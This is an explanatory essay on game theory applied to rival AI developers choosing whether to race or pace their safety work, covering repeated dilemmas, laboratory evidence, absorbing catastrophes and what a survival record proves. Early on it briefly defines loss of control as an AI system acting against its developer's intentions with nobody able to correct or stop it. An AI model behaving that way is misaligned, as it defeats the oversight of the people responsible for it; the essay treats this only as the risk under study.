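# Cooperation between AI developers when one failure would end the race for everyone

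## What is a social dilemma, and how does repetition help rivals cooperate?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each member of a group does better by looking after itself, but if all of them do so, they end up worse off than if they had all held back. Overfishing, price wars and arms races are examples, and competition to build advanced artificial intelligence may be another. The companies and states that build the most capable AI systems (developers, for short) want to be first, but moving faster leaves them less time to find out whether a system will do what they intend.

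Two such developers can each race, developing at full speed whatever the state of their safety work, or pace themselves, advancing capabilities no faster than that work allows. Both would prefer that both pace rather than race, because pacing costs less, leaves time for testing, and makes a loss of control less likely. In a loss of control, a system acts against its developer's intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. But each developer fears that if it slows down alone, the other will overtake it, so both race. It is not obvious whether either would slow down even if it could count on the other to do the same, and the answer determines what kind of problem they have.

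### Five games that look alike

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. With two players and two options each, four numbers per player describe the whole situation. By convention pacing counts as "cooperating" and racing as "defecting". A player who defects while the other cooperates gets T, the temptation. Each gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. A player who cooperates alone gets S, the sucker's payoff. Here is an example with made-up numbers, showing what developer A receives:

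| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **A races** | T = 5 | P = 2 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paced. "Both race" is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. "Both pace" is not one, because either developer could gain 2 by switching to racing alone.

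Any game with the order T > R > P > S has this structure and is called a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation who tried it out on colleagues in 1950. Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, so that an audience of psychologists could follow the game.

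Reorder the four payoffs and the problem changes, sometimes completely. Leaving aside equilibria in which players randomise, the five basic cases are these:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Nash equilibria of a single round | Obstacle to cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both race | Racing pays more whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Both pace, or both race | Doubt about the rival |
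| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One paces while the other races | Each wants the other to give way |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both race | Both actually prefer the race |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Both pace | None |

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare 3, and waiting for a stag alone 0. A hunter needs to be at least 75% sure of his partner to hunt stag, because at that probability his expected payoff is 3, the same as for a hare. Two developers in a stag hunt would slow down if each could count on the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would still race, and knowing that the rival will slow down would only make racing more attractive.

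In chicken, named after the game in which two drivers head straight at each other, being overtaken is bad but both racing is worse. A developer convinced that its rival will never yield therefore does best to yield itself, which gives each developer a reason to look as if it will never yield. In deadlock, both sides prefer racing each other to pacing together, so there is nothing to negotiate. In harmony, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does, perhaps because customers will not buy an unsafe product.

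The first four games can look identical from outside, since two developers may race in any of them, but the remedies differ. Reassurance and inspection may be enough in a stag hunt, while a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, and in deadlock neither party wants a remedy. Which game the AI race resembles depends on how developers weigh a shared catastrophe against coming second, and they may not all weigh it alike.

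Cooperation tends to get harder with more players. If restraint works only when everybody joins in, as when a single polluter can spoil a lake, the situation is a stag hunt with many hunters. A developer who thinks each of five rivals has an independent 50% chance of cooperating should expect all five to cooperate about 3% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia also describes a variant, due to the philosopher Philip Pettit, in which a lone holdout benefits from the others' restraint and also leaves them worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In his example, everyone disarms except one party, which can then subjugate the rest. The fear of being overtaken by a rival with much more powerful AI is a fear of this kind.

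### Playing the same game again

Flood and Dresher had their two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the two did not defect in every round. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, pointed out in comments on a draft of their report that a hundred rounds with the same partner is a different game from one round, and that a game with no fixed end is different from both. He also sketched a strategy that would keep two players cooperating in the open-ended version. Under this strategy, which game theorists now call grim trigger, a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever.

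Whether this works depends on how much the players value future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be a next round, or both multiplied together. A developer that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's and sees an 85% chance that the rivalry will continue has a discount factor of about 0.77. The round after next gets the weight δ², the one after that δ³, and so on. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), a payoff of R in every round forever is worth R/(1 − δ) today.

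Now suppose that B plays grim trigger. If A cooperates throughout, it collects R in every round:

R / (1 − δ)

If A defects, it collects T once. From the next round on B defects forever, A's best reply is to do the same, and A is left with P in every round:

T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first expression is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and collecting the terms in δ gives the grim-trigger condition:

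**δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)**

With the payoffs above (5, 3, 2 and 0), the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 2/3. At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperation is worth 3/0.5 = 6 and defection 5 + 2 = 7, so A defects. At 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 5 + 8 = 13, so A cooperates. Cooperating means giving up 2 points today in both cases, but at 0.8 A values future payoffs enough to make that worthwhile.

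A bigger prize for breaking away makes cooperation harder. If T rises from 5 to 8, the players need a discount factor of at least 5/6. A worse payoff from racing makes cooperation easier because the punishment is then harsher. With T still at 5 and P at 1 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 1/2. The condition does not include the sucker's payoff S, which is a weakness when it is used as a guide to what people do.

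Grim trigger is one of many strategies that can sustain cooperation, and such strategies can sustain other patterns of behaviour too. The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough and the game has no foreseeable end, they can sustain almost any pattern of behaviour that gives each of them more than the worst outcome the others could force on it. The players treat the pattern as an agreement and keep to it because anyone who departs from it would face a worse future. Permanent cooperation is one possible outcome, but Rasmusen (2005) stresses in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that permanent defection is another, as is almost anything in between. The theorem therefore shows that rivals can restrain themselves without a court or world government above them, but gives no reason to think that they will.

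Rivals who can foresee the end of a repeated game may fail to cooperate even in its early rounds. Suppose two developers know that they will face each other exactly 20 times. In round 20 they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In round 19 both know that they will defect in round 20 whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. It also applies to a longer game, and to one whose exact end is uncertain but must come by a date both players know. Rasmusen notes that the argument fails if the game has a constant chance of ending, because the expected future is then always as long as it was at the start. For AI developers, this suggests that a shared belief that somebody will have won by a known date could undo restraint well before that date.

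This reasoning holds only if each player is certain that the other is perfectly rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small suspicion that the other player might reciprocate is enough to allow cooperation until close to the end. Real people seem to follow roughly this pattern.

### Tournaments and laboratories

The best-known evidence on repeated dilemmas comes from computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. He invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The simplest of the 14 entries in the first tournament won. This program, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which by his account on the *Complexity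 of Cooperation Web Site* drew 62 entries from experts and hobbyists, and tit for tat won again. He attributed its success to four traits: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates at once, it forgives as soon as the other player returns to cooperating, and it is easy for the other player to understand. He and the biologist William Hamilton later argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that this kind of reciprocity can get started in an uncooperative population and, once established, resist being displaced by other strategies.

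Later work has somewhat weakened the case for tit for tat itself. How well a strategy does depends on which others it meets, and tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty in a rerun that closely copied Axelrod's set-up some twenty years later. The broader point about reciprocity has held up better. But a tournament only measures how well programs score, while cooperation between real rivals depends on what people choose to do.

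For that there are laboratory experiments. The usual method is to pair people up, have them play a prisoner's dilemma for money, and let a computer decide after each round, with a known probability, whether the pair plays another. That probability serves as the discount factor. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled the raw data from 15 papers of this type, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. (One or both of them had co-authored the papers behind two thirds of those choices; they report that the main results survive when they use only other people's data.)

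Their first finding is that players cooperate more when another round is likely, and that this effect grows with experience. Using the payoffs of one of the earliest experiments, they estimate how often players cooperate in the opening round of a match. Beginners cooperate 49% of the time when the chance of another round is about 0.1, and 62% when it is about 0.9. By the fifteenth match, with a new partner in each, the rates are 20% and 81%.

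The grim-trigger condition is fairly good at separating games with more cooperation from games with less. The table shows the share of players who cooperate in the first round when their game meets the condition and when it doesn't. The lower half uses a stricter test, risk dominance.

| | Match 1 | Match 7 | Match 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim-trigger condition fails | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Grim-trigger condition holds | 51% | 49% | 53% |
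| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

When the condition fails, cooperation declines. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already found this in their own experiment, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, where cooperation fell to the low levels of one-shot games as players gained experience. When the condition holds, only about half of the players cooperate, and practice hardly changes that. The condition therefore looks close to necessary but is clearly not sufficient.

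The reason has to do with the missing S. In the example with a discount factor of 0.8, suppose each player picks either grim trigger or constant defection for the whole game. Two grim players get 15 each, and two defectors get 10 each. If a grim player meets a defector, the defector gets 13 and the grim player, who loses the first round, gets 8. The order is now 15 > 13 > 10 > 8, which is a stag hunt. Repetition has turned a game in which cooperation was hopeless into one in which it depends on trust. The dilemma remains, because a player who doubts the other has good reason to worry about S.

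Risk dominance measures how much trust cooperation requires. Cooperation is risk dominant if grim trigger is the better choice for someone who gives the other player a 50% chance of playing grim trigger and a 50% chance of always defecting. In the example this requires a discount factor of 0.8, well above the 2/3 at which cooperation first becomes possible. Two experiments in the survey used equivalent payoffs, one with a continuation probability below 0.8 and one above. At 0.75, a player must be about 67% confident that the other is playing grim trigger for cooperation to be the better choice. An estimated 64% of participants always defected, and another 14% defected first and reciprocated afterwards. At 0.875, the necessary confidence drops to about 29%, and an estimated 18% always defected while 70% played grim trigger or tit for tat. These were different experiments with different participants,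 so the exact figures should be treated with caution, but the gap is large.

Trust also depends on a player's past partners. A player whose last partner cooperated in the first round is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of the next match, usually against someone else. A few early encounters could therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs to form quite different habits.

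To test whether an uncertain ending itself encourages cooperation, or whether any long game would, Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* used games of fixed length as a control. It found significantly more cooperation when the ending was random. Other experiments have found smaller differences or none in average cooperation, for instance in games where players contribute to a common pot. Across the fixed-length experiments, cooperation repeatedly falls close to zero in the last round. The theory correctly predicts this drop but underestimates how much players cooperate in the first round.

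Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that altruism, patience, gender or attitude to risk affects cooperation in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium. When one group of researchers asked players for their motives, the most common answer was earning the most points in the long run. If these findings carry over to companies and governments, which nobody has shown, the good intentions of those in charge matter less than the conditions under which they interact. Players in the experiments know the payoffs and the odds of another round, and in most of the experiments they see every move, whereas AI developers would argue about these things.

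### What repetition needs

The first requirement is that each side can see what the other did, because every strategy above reacts to it. The information doesn't have to be perfect. In one set of experiments, a computer reversed one choice in eight before carrying it out, so players could not tell a betrayal from an accident. People still cooperated, by becoming more patient with each other. The share playing strategies that wait before punishing, or that return to cooperation afterwards, was 74%, compared with 47% when information was perfect. But in another experiment, where players saw only a noisy signal of each other's choice, cooperation fell as the noise increased, and in some settings players who began by cooperating could not keep it up.

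Punishment has to be credible, meaning that the injured party would still want to carry it out when the time comes. Grim trigger passes this test. Once each player expects the other to defect, defecting yields 2 and cooperating yields 0, so retaliating is in each player's interest. Tit for tat often fails the test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once, they then take turns defecting, and in each round the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. At a discount factor of 0.8, retaliating is worth about 13.9 to the injured player, while overlooking the defection and continuing to cooperate is worth 15. With three or more players, the others also need, as Rasmusen explains, some way to punish a deviator without punishing themselves. Developers who respond to a cheat by all racing again do not obviously meet this condition, since they return to the race along with the cheat.

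Cooperation also requires players to keep valuing the future enough, and an endless game does not guarantee that. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, construct a case in which the discount factor starts near 1 and falls towards 1/2 without ever reaching it. Each player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If a player who defects alone gets 4, the grim-trigger threshold is exactly 1/2, so the discount factor always stays above it and the players can sustain cooperation. If a lone defector gets 5, the threshold is 3/5, and the discount factor eventually falls below it for good. Cooperation is impossible from then on, and players who foresee this have no reason to cooperate in the round before, or in any earlier round. They therefore defect from the first move, as they would in a game with a known last round, even though they start out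 patient and this game never ends.

The last requirement is that players must be able to survive their mistakes, which are common. It is easy to overlook because ordinary repeated games meet it automatically. When two tit-for-tat players each have even a small chance of making an error, one error sets off a long run of retaliation, and over a long game their average payoff falls to that of two players choosing at random, which is 2.5 per round in the example instead of 3. Forgiving some defections fixes this. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a formula, due to Per Molander, for how often a player can forgive before less forgiving rivals start to profit from it. With these payoffs, the limit is one defection in three. Players also need to make mistakes to learn. The laboratory players who cooperated 81% of the time had already played fourteen matches, in which misjudging a partner cost them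 a little money. Forgiveness and learning both depend on later rounds, and there would be none after a terminal failure, since no player could act, earn or learn again.

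## What changes when one failure ends the game for everyone?

Game theorists call a state "absorbing" if players can enter it but never leave. A terminal failure is an absorbing state, and adding one to the developers' game makes cooperation easier in some ways and harder in others.

### A repeated game that can end for good

The payoffs are the same as before: T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. After both developers collect their payoffs in each round, a terminal failure may occur. Its probability (the hazard) is zero if both pace, h₁ if one races and h₂ if both race. After a failure, everyone gets zero in every later round. The discount factor δ now covers only impatience and the ordinary reasons a rivalry might end.

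Suppose both developers play grim trigger. Pacing throughout is still worth R/(1 − δ), but mutual racing is worth less than it was. Call its value V. The developers get P now, and with probability 1 − h₂ they survive to face the same prospects in the next round:

V = P + δ(1 − h₂)V, which gives V = P / (1 − δ(1 − h₂))

A developer that breaks the agreement gets T once, survives the round with probability 1 − h₁, and then gets V. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection if

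**R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δ(1 − h₁)P / (1 − δ(1 − h₂))**

With both hazards at zero, this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition, which fails at a discount factor of 0.5 because defection is worth 7 and cooperation 6. If h₁ is 0.3 and h₂ is 0.5, mutual racing is worth 2/0.75, or about 2.67, down from 4. Defection is then worth 5 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 2.67, or about 5.93. Cooperation is still worth 6, so the condition now holds. The developers are as impatient as before, but defecting now carries a 30% chance of losing all later payoffs.

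However, it only barely holds. A developer that is unsure whether its rival is playing grim trigger or always racing would have to be about 96% confident in grim trigger before pacing became the better choice. The laboratory results that Dal Bó and Fréchette collected suggest that people rarely cooperate when they need to be that confident in the other player. The hazard helps more when the players are more patient. At a discount factor of 0.8, the necessary confidence is 50% in the ordinary game and about 15% in the game with these hazards.

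The threat of a terminal failure may not deter a developer that cares little about the future. Even if racing alone were certain to cause such a failure, the defector would still collect 5 before the game ended. With a discount factor below 0.4, it would prefer that to collecting 3 in every round, because the failure takes away only future payoffs. The threat would also deter developers at lower discount factors if their leaders regarded the failure as worse than earning nothing, for example because it would kill them or everyone.

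The overall level of the payoffs also starts to matter. In the ordinary game only the differences between payoffs matter, so adding 1 to all four leaves the threshold at 2/3. With the hazards above and a discount factor of 0.5, adding 1 makes cooperation worth 8 and defection worth 7.4, so cooperation holds. Subtracting 1 makes them worth 4 and about 4.47, so cooperation fails. A developer with a profitable business therefore has more reason to be careful than one that is running out of money, even if both would gain equally from cheating.

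With enough patience, the hazard can do the work of punishment. Suppose B would go on pacing whatever A did. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, A should exploit such a rival every time. Here, racing for one round gains A the difference between T and R, but with probability h₁ it costs A the whole future of mutual pacing. A does better to pace if

δh₁R / (1 − δ) ≥ T − R

With h₁ at 0.3, this holds for any discount factor above about 0.69. The two developers are then in a stag hunt, because mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. It remains one because a developer that paces alone gets nothing and still faces the danger its rival creates.

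### When pacing is not entirely safe

All this assumes that a failure cannot happen while both developers pace, but safety work might only make it less likely. If a hazard h₀ remains under mutual pacing, cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ(1 − h₀)). At a discount factor of 0.5 and a remaining hazard of 10% a round, that is 3/0.55, or about 5.45. Defection is still worth 5.93, so cooperation fails. A remaining hazard of just over 1% would be enough to make it fail.

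The remaining hazard acts like extra impatience, and the laboratory players did cooperate less when another round was less likely. In most experiments, though, a longer expected game also changes what players think their partners will do. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) removed that complication by having people play against robots they knew were using grim trigger. First-round cooperation still rose with the chance that the game would continue.

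How much safer pacing is than racing matters most. In the example, the 10% hazard raises the discount factor needed for cooperation from 0.49 to 0.56, which is still below the 0.67 needed when there is no danger. But pacing might be only slightly safer, with a hazard per round of 25% if both developers pace, 30% if one races and 35% if both race. Developers with a discount factor of 0.75 would then race, although they would cooperate if failure were impossible. A developer that expects disaster whether or not it races has little reason to hold back, and in that respect extreme pessimism has the same effect as indifference.

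A constant hazard also compounds. At 10% a round, the developers have a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds and about a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty. Unless the hazard falls as safety work advances, pacing only delays failure.

### Retaliation that endangers the injured party

In the ordinary game, the threat to race back at a cheat was credible because racing back had a payoff of 2, while pacing alone had a payoff of 0. When one failure ends the game for everyone, racing back also raises the hazard from h₁ to h₂ for the retaliating developer as well as the cheat. Whether that developer would still retaliate depends on how bad it is to fall behind.

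Suppose that a developer that paces alone does tolerably well, so that S is 1.5. The hazards are again 0.3 and 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.95. Racing back is then worth about 3.81. Staying safe for one more round and racing only afterwards is worth 4.03, and never retaliating is worth 4.48. The injured developer would rather leave the cheating unpunished, and a rival who can work this out has nothing to fear from the threat. In general, racing back is credible only if

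S ≤ P × (1 − δ(1 − h₁)) / (1 − δ(1 − h₂))

The limit is about 1.28 at a discount factor of 0.95 and about 1.73 at 0.5, so an impatient developer with the same payoffs would retaliate. Retaliating gains an extra half point now but reduces the chance of still being in the game later, so it leaves a developer worse off if it cares much about future payoffs.

The empty threat does no harm here because neither developer needs it to be deterred from racing. Even against a rival who never retaliates, racing for one round is worth about 44.9, while pacing throughout is worth 60. An empty threat becomes a problem when the danger from racing alone is too small to deter a developer. The next table keeps S at 1.5 but lowers the hazards to 0.1 for one racer and 0.3 for two. It shows A's payoff from keeping or breaking the agreement, and B's payoff, after A has broken it, from racing back at once or pacing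 for one more round first.

| Discount factor | A paces throughout | A races, and both race from then on | A races once, and B never retaliates | B races back at once | B paces one more round first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.50 | 6.86 | 9.05 | 3.45 | 3.36 |
| 0.8 | 15.00 | 8.27 | 15.80 | 4.55 | 4.77 |
| 0.9 | 30.00 | 9.38 | 29.30 | 5.41 | 5.88 |

As the developers become more patient, the threat of mutual racing first works, then fails, and finally becomes unnecessary. At a patience level of 0.6, B would retaliate if A raced, so A paces. At 0.8, A would pace if it believed the threat, but B would not retaliate, so A races. At 0.9, B still would not retaliate, but A paces because it values the future enough for a 10% hazard to deter it.

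In the middle case the developers are playing chicken. Racing alone permanently is worth 17.86, mutual pacing 15, pacing alone 5.36 and mutual racing 4.55. They could still support an agreement with a different punishment, in which the cheat must pace while the injured developer races. Cheating would then be worth only 8.86, and neither side could gain by abandoning the punishment once it had begun. But each would much rather be the one that races, and a developer that has just taken the lead by cheating may be reluctant to pace. Even if it agreed, the hazard would stay at 10% a round throughout the punishment.

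### Why patience no longer guarantees cooperation

Early work on absorbing states studied whether games have a value or an equilibrium, rather than whether players cooperate. Kohlberg (1974), in *Repeated Games with Absorbing States*, studied two players, one of whom gains whatever the other loses, in a game where reaching certain payoffs fixes all later payoffs. He proved that the value of such a game approaches a limit as the number of rounds grows. According to *A Proof of the Vieille Result Using a Kind of Discount Factor* (2011), Thuijsman and Vrieze showed in 1989 that two players whose interests are not strictly opposed have at least an approximate equilibrium if the game has only one non-absorbing state. The developers' game has this form, with one state in which the race is on and another after the failure. But the theorem does not guarantee cooperation, because an equilibrium in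 which both developers race until the end would also satisfy it.

For cooperation, the relevant result is a version of the folk theorem by Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*. A stochastic game is one in which payoffs depend on a state that the players' actions can change, such as the size of a fish stock. Dutta showed that in a wide range of these games very patient players can sustain the same variety of outcomes as in an ordinary repeated game. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, list what the theorem assumes:

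- The payoffs that the players can reach in the long run do not depend on the state in which they start.
- The same is true of the worst long-run payoff that the others can force on each player.
- The set of reachable payoffs has full dimension, which means roughly that the players' interests are distinct enough for one to be rewarded or punished separately from the rest.

*The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) uses a related condition, irreducibility, which requires that no single player can prevent the game from reaching any of its states. A fish stock that recovers whenever most boats stay in port may meet this condition, but one that can go extinct does not.

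A terminal failure breaks these assumptions. The developers can reach a range of positive payoffs while the race is on, but only zero after the failure. As an extreme case, Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-shot game is also the first round of a stochastic game that then moves into an absorbing state. Patience cannot help in such a game, because nothing the players do in the first round affects what comes later. In less extreme cases, players can reason backwards from the irreversible event, much as they would from a known last round.

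Very patient developers can cooperate if pacing is safe, even though their game breaks the assumptions. But there is no longer a general guarantee that enough patience makes cooperation possible, so each game has to be analysed separately, and in some the outcome is bad. *The Castle on the Hill* (Levine, 2000) analyses a simple game with irreversible moves that has only one equilibrium for a broad range of discount factors, including some close to 1. The equilibrium for patient players is worse for them than the one for impatient players.

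Patience can also make fighting more attractive if the winner keeps its advantage. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) model conflict over time and find that rivals waste more on conflict when they value the future more. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009) extends the argument to cases, such as wars and lawsuits, where open conflict leaves the adversaries in very different positions than a settlement would. In the accompanying laboratory experiment, people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. A permanent lead in AI would be such a position, and would give the race a second absorbing state. A patient developer would have more to gain from reaching it, as well as more to lose from a shared failure.

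### A catastrophe that can only be postponed

In *Catastrophe and Cooperation*, Heijnen and Dam (2018) analyze how an absorbing state affects an agreement. Their players are countries facing a possible climate catastrophe. Before it happens, every country produces the same output, y, in each period and decides how much of it, m, to spend on reducing emissions. The more the countries spend in total, the higher the probability p that they avoid the catastrophe for another period. Because p is always below 1, they can postpone the catastrophe but never rule it out. The catastrophe permanently cuts each country's output to a fraction α of its previous level, and α differs between countries.

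Let u stand for the benefit that a country gets from what it has left to consume. Its average welfare over time, with later periods discounted, is then

V = u(αy) + [(1 − δ) / (1 − δp)] × [u(y − m) − u(αy)]

The first term is the country's payoff after the catastrophe, which no agreement can improve. The second is the extra payoff the country gets until then, multiplied by the weight it gives to that period. If p is 0.926, the weight is about 0.77 at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 0.12 at 0.99, and it shrinks towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

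This is why Dutta's theorem does not carry over. Punishment can last forever in an ordinary repeated game, but here it can last only until the catastrophe, so it affects only the second term. When p is 0.926, the catastrophe comes after 13.5 periods on average, however patient the countries are.

Heijnen and Dam illustrate the model with five countries, a discount factor of 0.8 and u equal to the square root of consumption. Country 1 would lose 5% of its output in the catastrophe and country 5 would lose 20%. The table compares three cases: the plan that maximises the countries' joint welfare, the best agreement that all five would keep to, and no agreement. In the second case, if any country cheats, all five go back to what they would spend without an agreement.

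| | Output lost in the catastrophe | Spending: joint optimum | Spending: best stable agreement | Spending: no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 5% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Country 2 | 8.75% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Country 3 | 12.5% | 2.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Country 4 | 16.25% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| Country 5 | 20% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| Chance per period that the catastrophe holds off | | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.851 |
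| Average number of periods until it comes | | 13.5 | 13.5 | 6.7 |

The agreement provides almost exactly as much safety as the joint optimum and roughly doubles the time before the catastrophe, but it cannot divide the burden equally. Countries 1 and 2 would be worse off under the joint optimum than with no agreement, so they will take part only if they contribute less, and the countries with the most to lose make up the difference.

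A harsher penalty would sustain the equal split. If all the others stopped spending whenever one country cheated, even country 1 would pay its 2.2% at a discount factor of 0.8. But this threat seems hard to believe. Country 5 spends 4.4% of its output without any agreement, purely to protect itself, and if nobody spent anything, the catastrophe would have a 90% chance of arriving in each period. A country that stopped spending to punish another would endanger itself, like the developer that responds to a cheat by racing.

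Even with this penalty, the joint optimum stops being stable when countries are extremely patient. Heijnen and Dam report that this happens at a discount factor of 0.99996, but their formulas suggest that it happens well below that. At 0.99, the joint optimum would have each country spend about 5.4% of its output in every period. Country 1 would lose only 5% in the catastrophe, so it would do better to stop paying and let the catastrophe come.

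They explain the result by saying that a very patient decision-maker knows the catastrophe will come eventually, so gives little weight to delaying it. On this account, countries may find it easier to cooperate if they are somewhat impatient. This explains why punishments are weak. It explains the example less convincingly, because there patience raises the optimal effort and the agreement fails when country 1's share of the cost becomes too large.

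Either way, the result depends on the catastrophe being inevitable. If the countries could remove the hazard altogether, they would have an endless future to protect, and more patience would again favour cooperation. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing AI firms in this situation. Pacing at the level that safety research has reached carries no hazard, and more patience favours pacing. Whether patient developers are more likely to hold back therefore depends partly on whether safety work can bring the hazard close to zero or can only delay a failure.

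Unlike a terminal failure, the climate catastrophe also leaves the countries alive and consuming 80% to 95% of what they produced before. This makes the catastrophe much worse for some countries than for others, which causes much of the difficulty in the example. In a second example, with six countries, the equal split was stable even under the milder penalty as long as the countries' exposure differed little. A failure that destroyed every developer would hit them all equally hard, which should make an agreement easier to reach. They might still disagree about how likely it is, and a developer whose estimate of the danger is a tenth of its rivals' would bargain much as country 1 does.

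## What can rivals learn before a failure they could not survive?

Developers who disagree about a danger would ordinarily find out from experience who was right. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) explains why this does not work for the worst dangers. People have learned to live with epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by trial and error, because these have happened many times and left survivors to learn from them. A disaster that ended humanity would leave nobody to learn from it, so any precautions have to be taken beforehand. Bostrom adds that institutions and instincts shaped by survivable disasters may be poor guides here, since people find it hard to take seriously a disaster nobody has witnessed.

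Rivals can also learn about a failure without experiencing it. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, and they did not need a series of trials to establish it. Some people have also worried that particle accelerators could set off a physical catastrophe. Cosmic rays provide some reassurance, because they collide in nature at far higher energies than any accelerator reaches, apparently without harm. But Bostrom points out that something other than energy might matter, in which case the natural collisions would be a poor guide. In place of direct experience, AI developers can similarly use their record of survival so far and of smaller failures.

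### What a clean record shows

Suppose that a developer builds a series of ever more capable systems. It thinks it equally likely that these steps carry no risk of terminal failure and that each carries a risk of 10%. It then takes five steps and survives. If there was no risk, survival was certain. If the risk was 10% a step, the chance of surviving all five was 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Bayes' rule, which weighs each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted what happened, gives the probability that the steps are risky after all:

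(0.5 × 0.59) / (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.37

If a developer starts out thinking it equally likely that each step carries a 10% risk of fatal failure or no risk, then after five safe steps it should still give the risky hypothesis a probability of about 37%. Its estimate of the danger in the next step falls only from 5% to 3.7%. If a hundred developers in separate worlds each took five steps at a 10% risk, about 59 would have no failures, and many might credit their own good judgement.

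How much rivals can learn from surviving depends on the size of the risk. The next table compares "no risk" with three different risks per step, starting from even odds each time.

| Suspected risk per step | Probability that it is real after 5 survived steps | After 20 survived steps | Steps needed to bring it below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | Almost 0% | 5 |
| 10% | 37% | 11% | 28 |
| 1% | 49% | 45% | 293 |

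Survival soon rules out a very large risk but is only weak evidence against a small one. Gathering this evidence is also dangerous. A developer that really faces a 10% risk at each step has only about a 5% chance of surviving the 28 steps in the table. The same problem arises in general, because survival is strong evidence against a danger only if that danger would probably have killed the developer.

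A clean record can even lead a developer to abandon restraint. Take the payoffs from before, 5 for racing alone and 3 for pacing together, with a discount factor of 0.8, and suppose that B paces whatever A does. A is 70% sure that racing alone carries a hazard of 40% a round, and otherwise thinks it harmless. Racing for good is worth about 9.6 to A if it is hazardous and 25 if it is harmless, or 14.2 on average. Pacing is worth 15, so A paces. Now suppose that A races for one round anyway, perhaps because a manager ignores the policy, and nothing happens. A's confidence in the danger drops to 58%, which raises the expected value of racing to 16.0, so A goes on racing even though the hazard has not changed. In the laboratory, players who misjudged a partner lost a little money and gradually learned to cooperate, whereas A learned to race because its mistake did no harm.

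### A threshold that nobody can see

These calculations assume that every step is equally dangerous. The danger might instead begin at some level of capability that nobody can locate in advance. *Threatening thresholds* (Diekert, 2017) studies this kind of problem through the example of several users who share a freshwater reservoir. They know that their present consumption is safe because salt water has not seeped in. If they draw the water down past a certain level, salt water will seep in and spoil the reservoir permanently, but they do not know what that level is. When they take a little more and nothing happens, they learn that the new level is safe, but not where beyond it the threshold lies.

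Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The first ten units carry a risk of 10%. Users who have safely reached 50 know that the threshold is somewhere in the remaining 50, so the next ten units carry a risk of 20%, and from 80 the risk is 50%. Each success therefore makes the next step more dangerous, whereas it made the next step look safer when the risk per step was constant. A developer cannot tell from a clean record alone which of these situations it is in.

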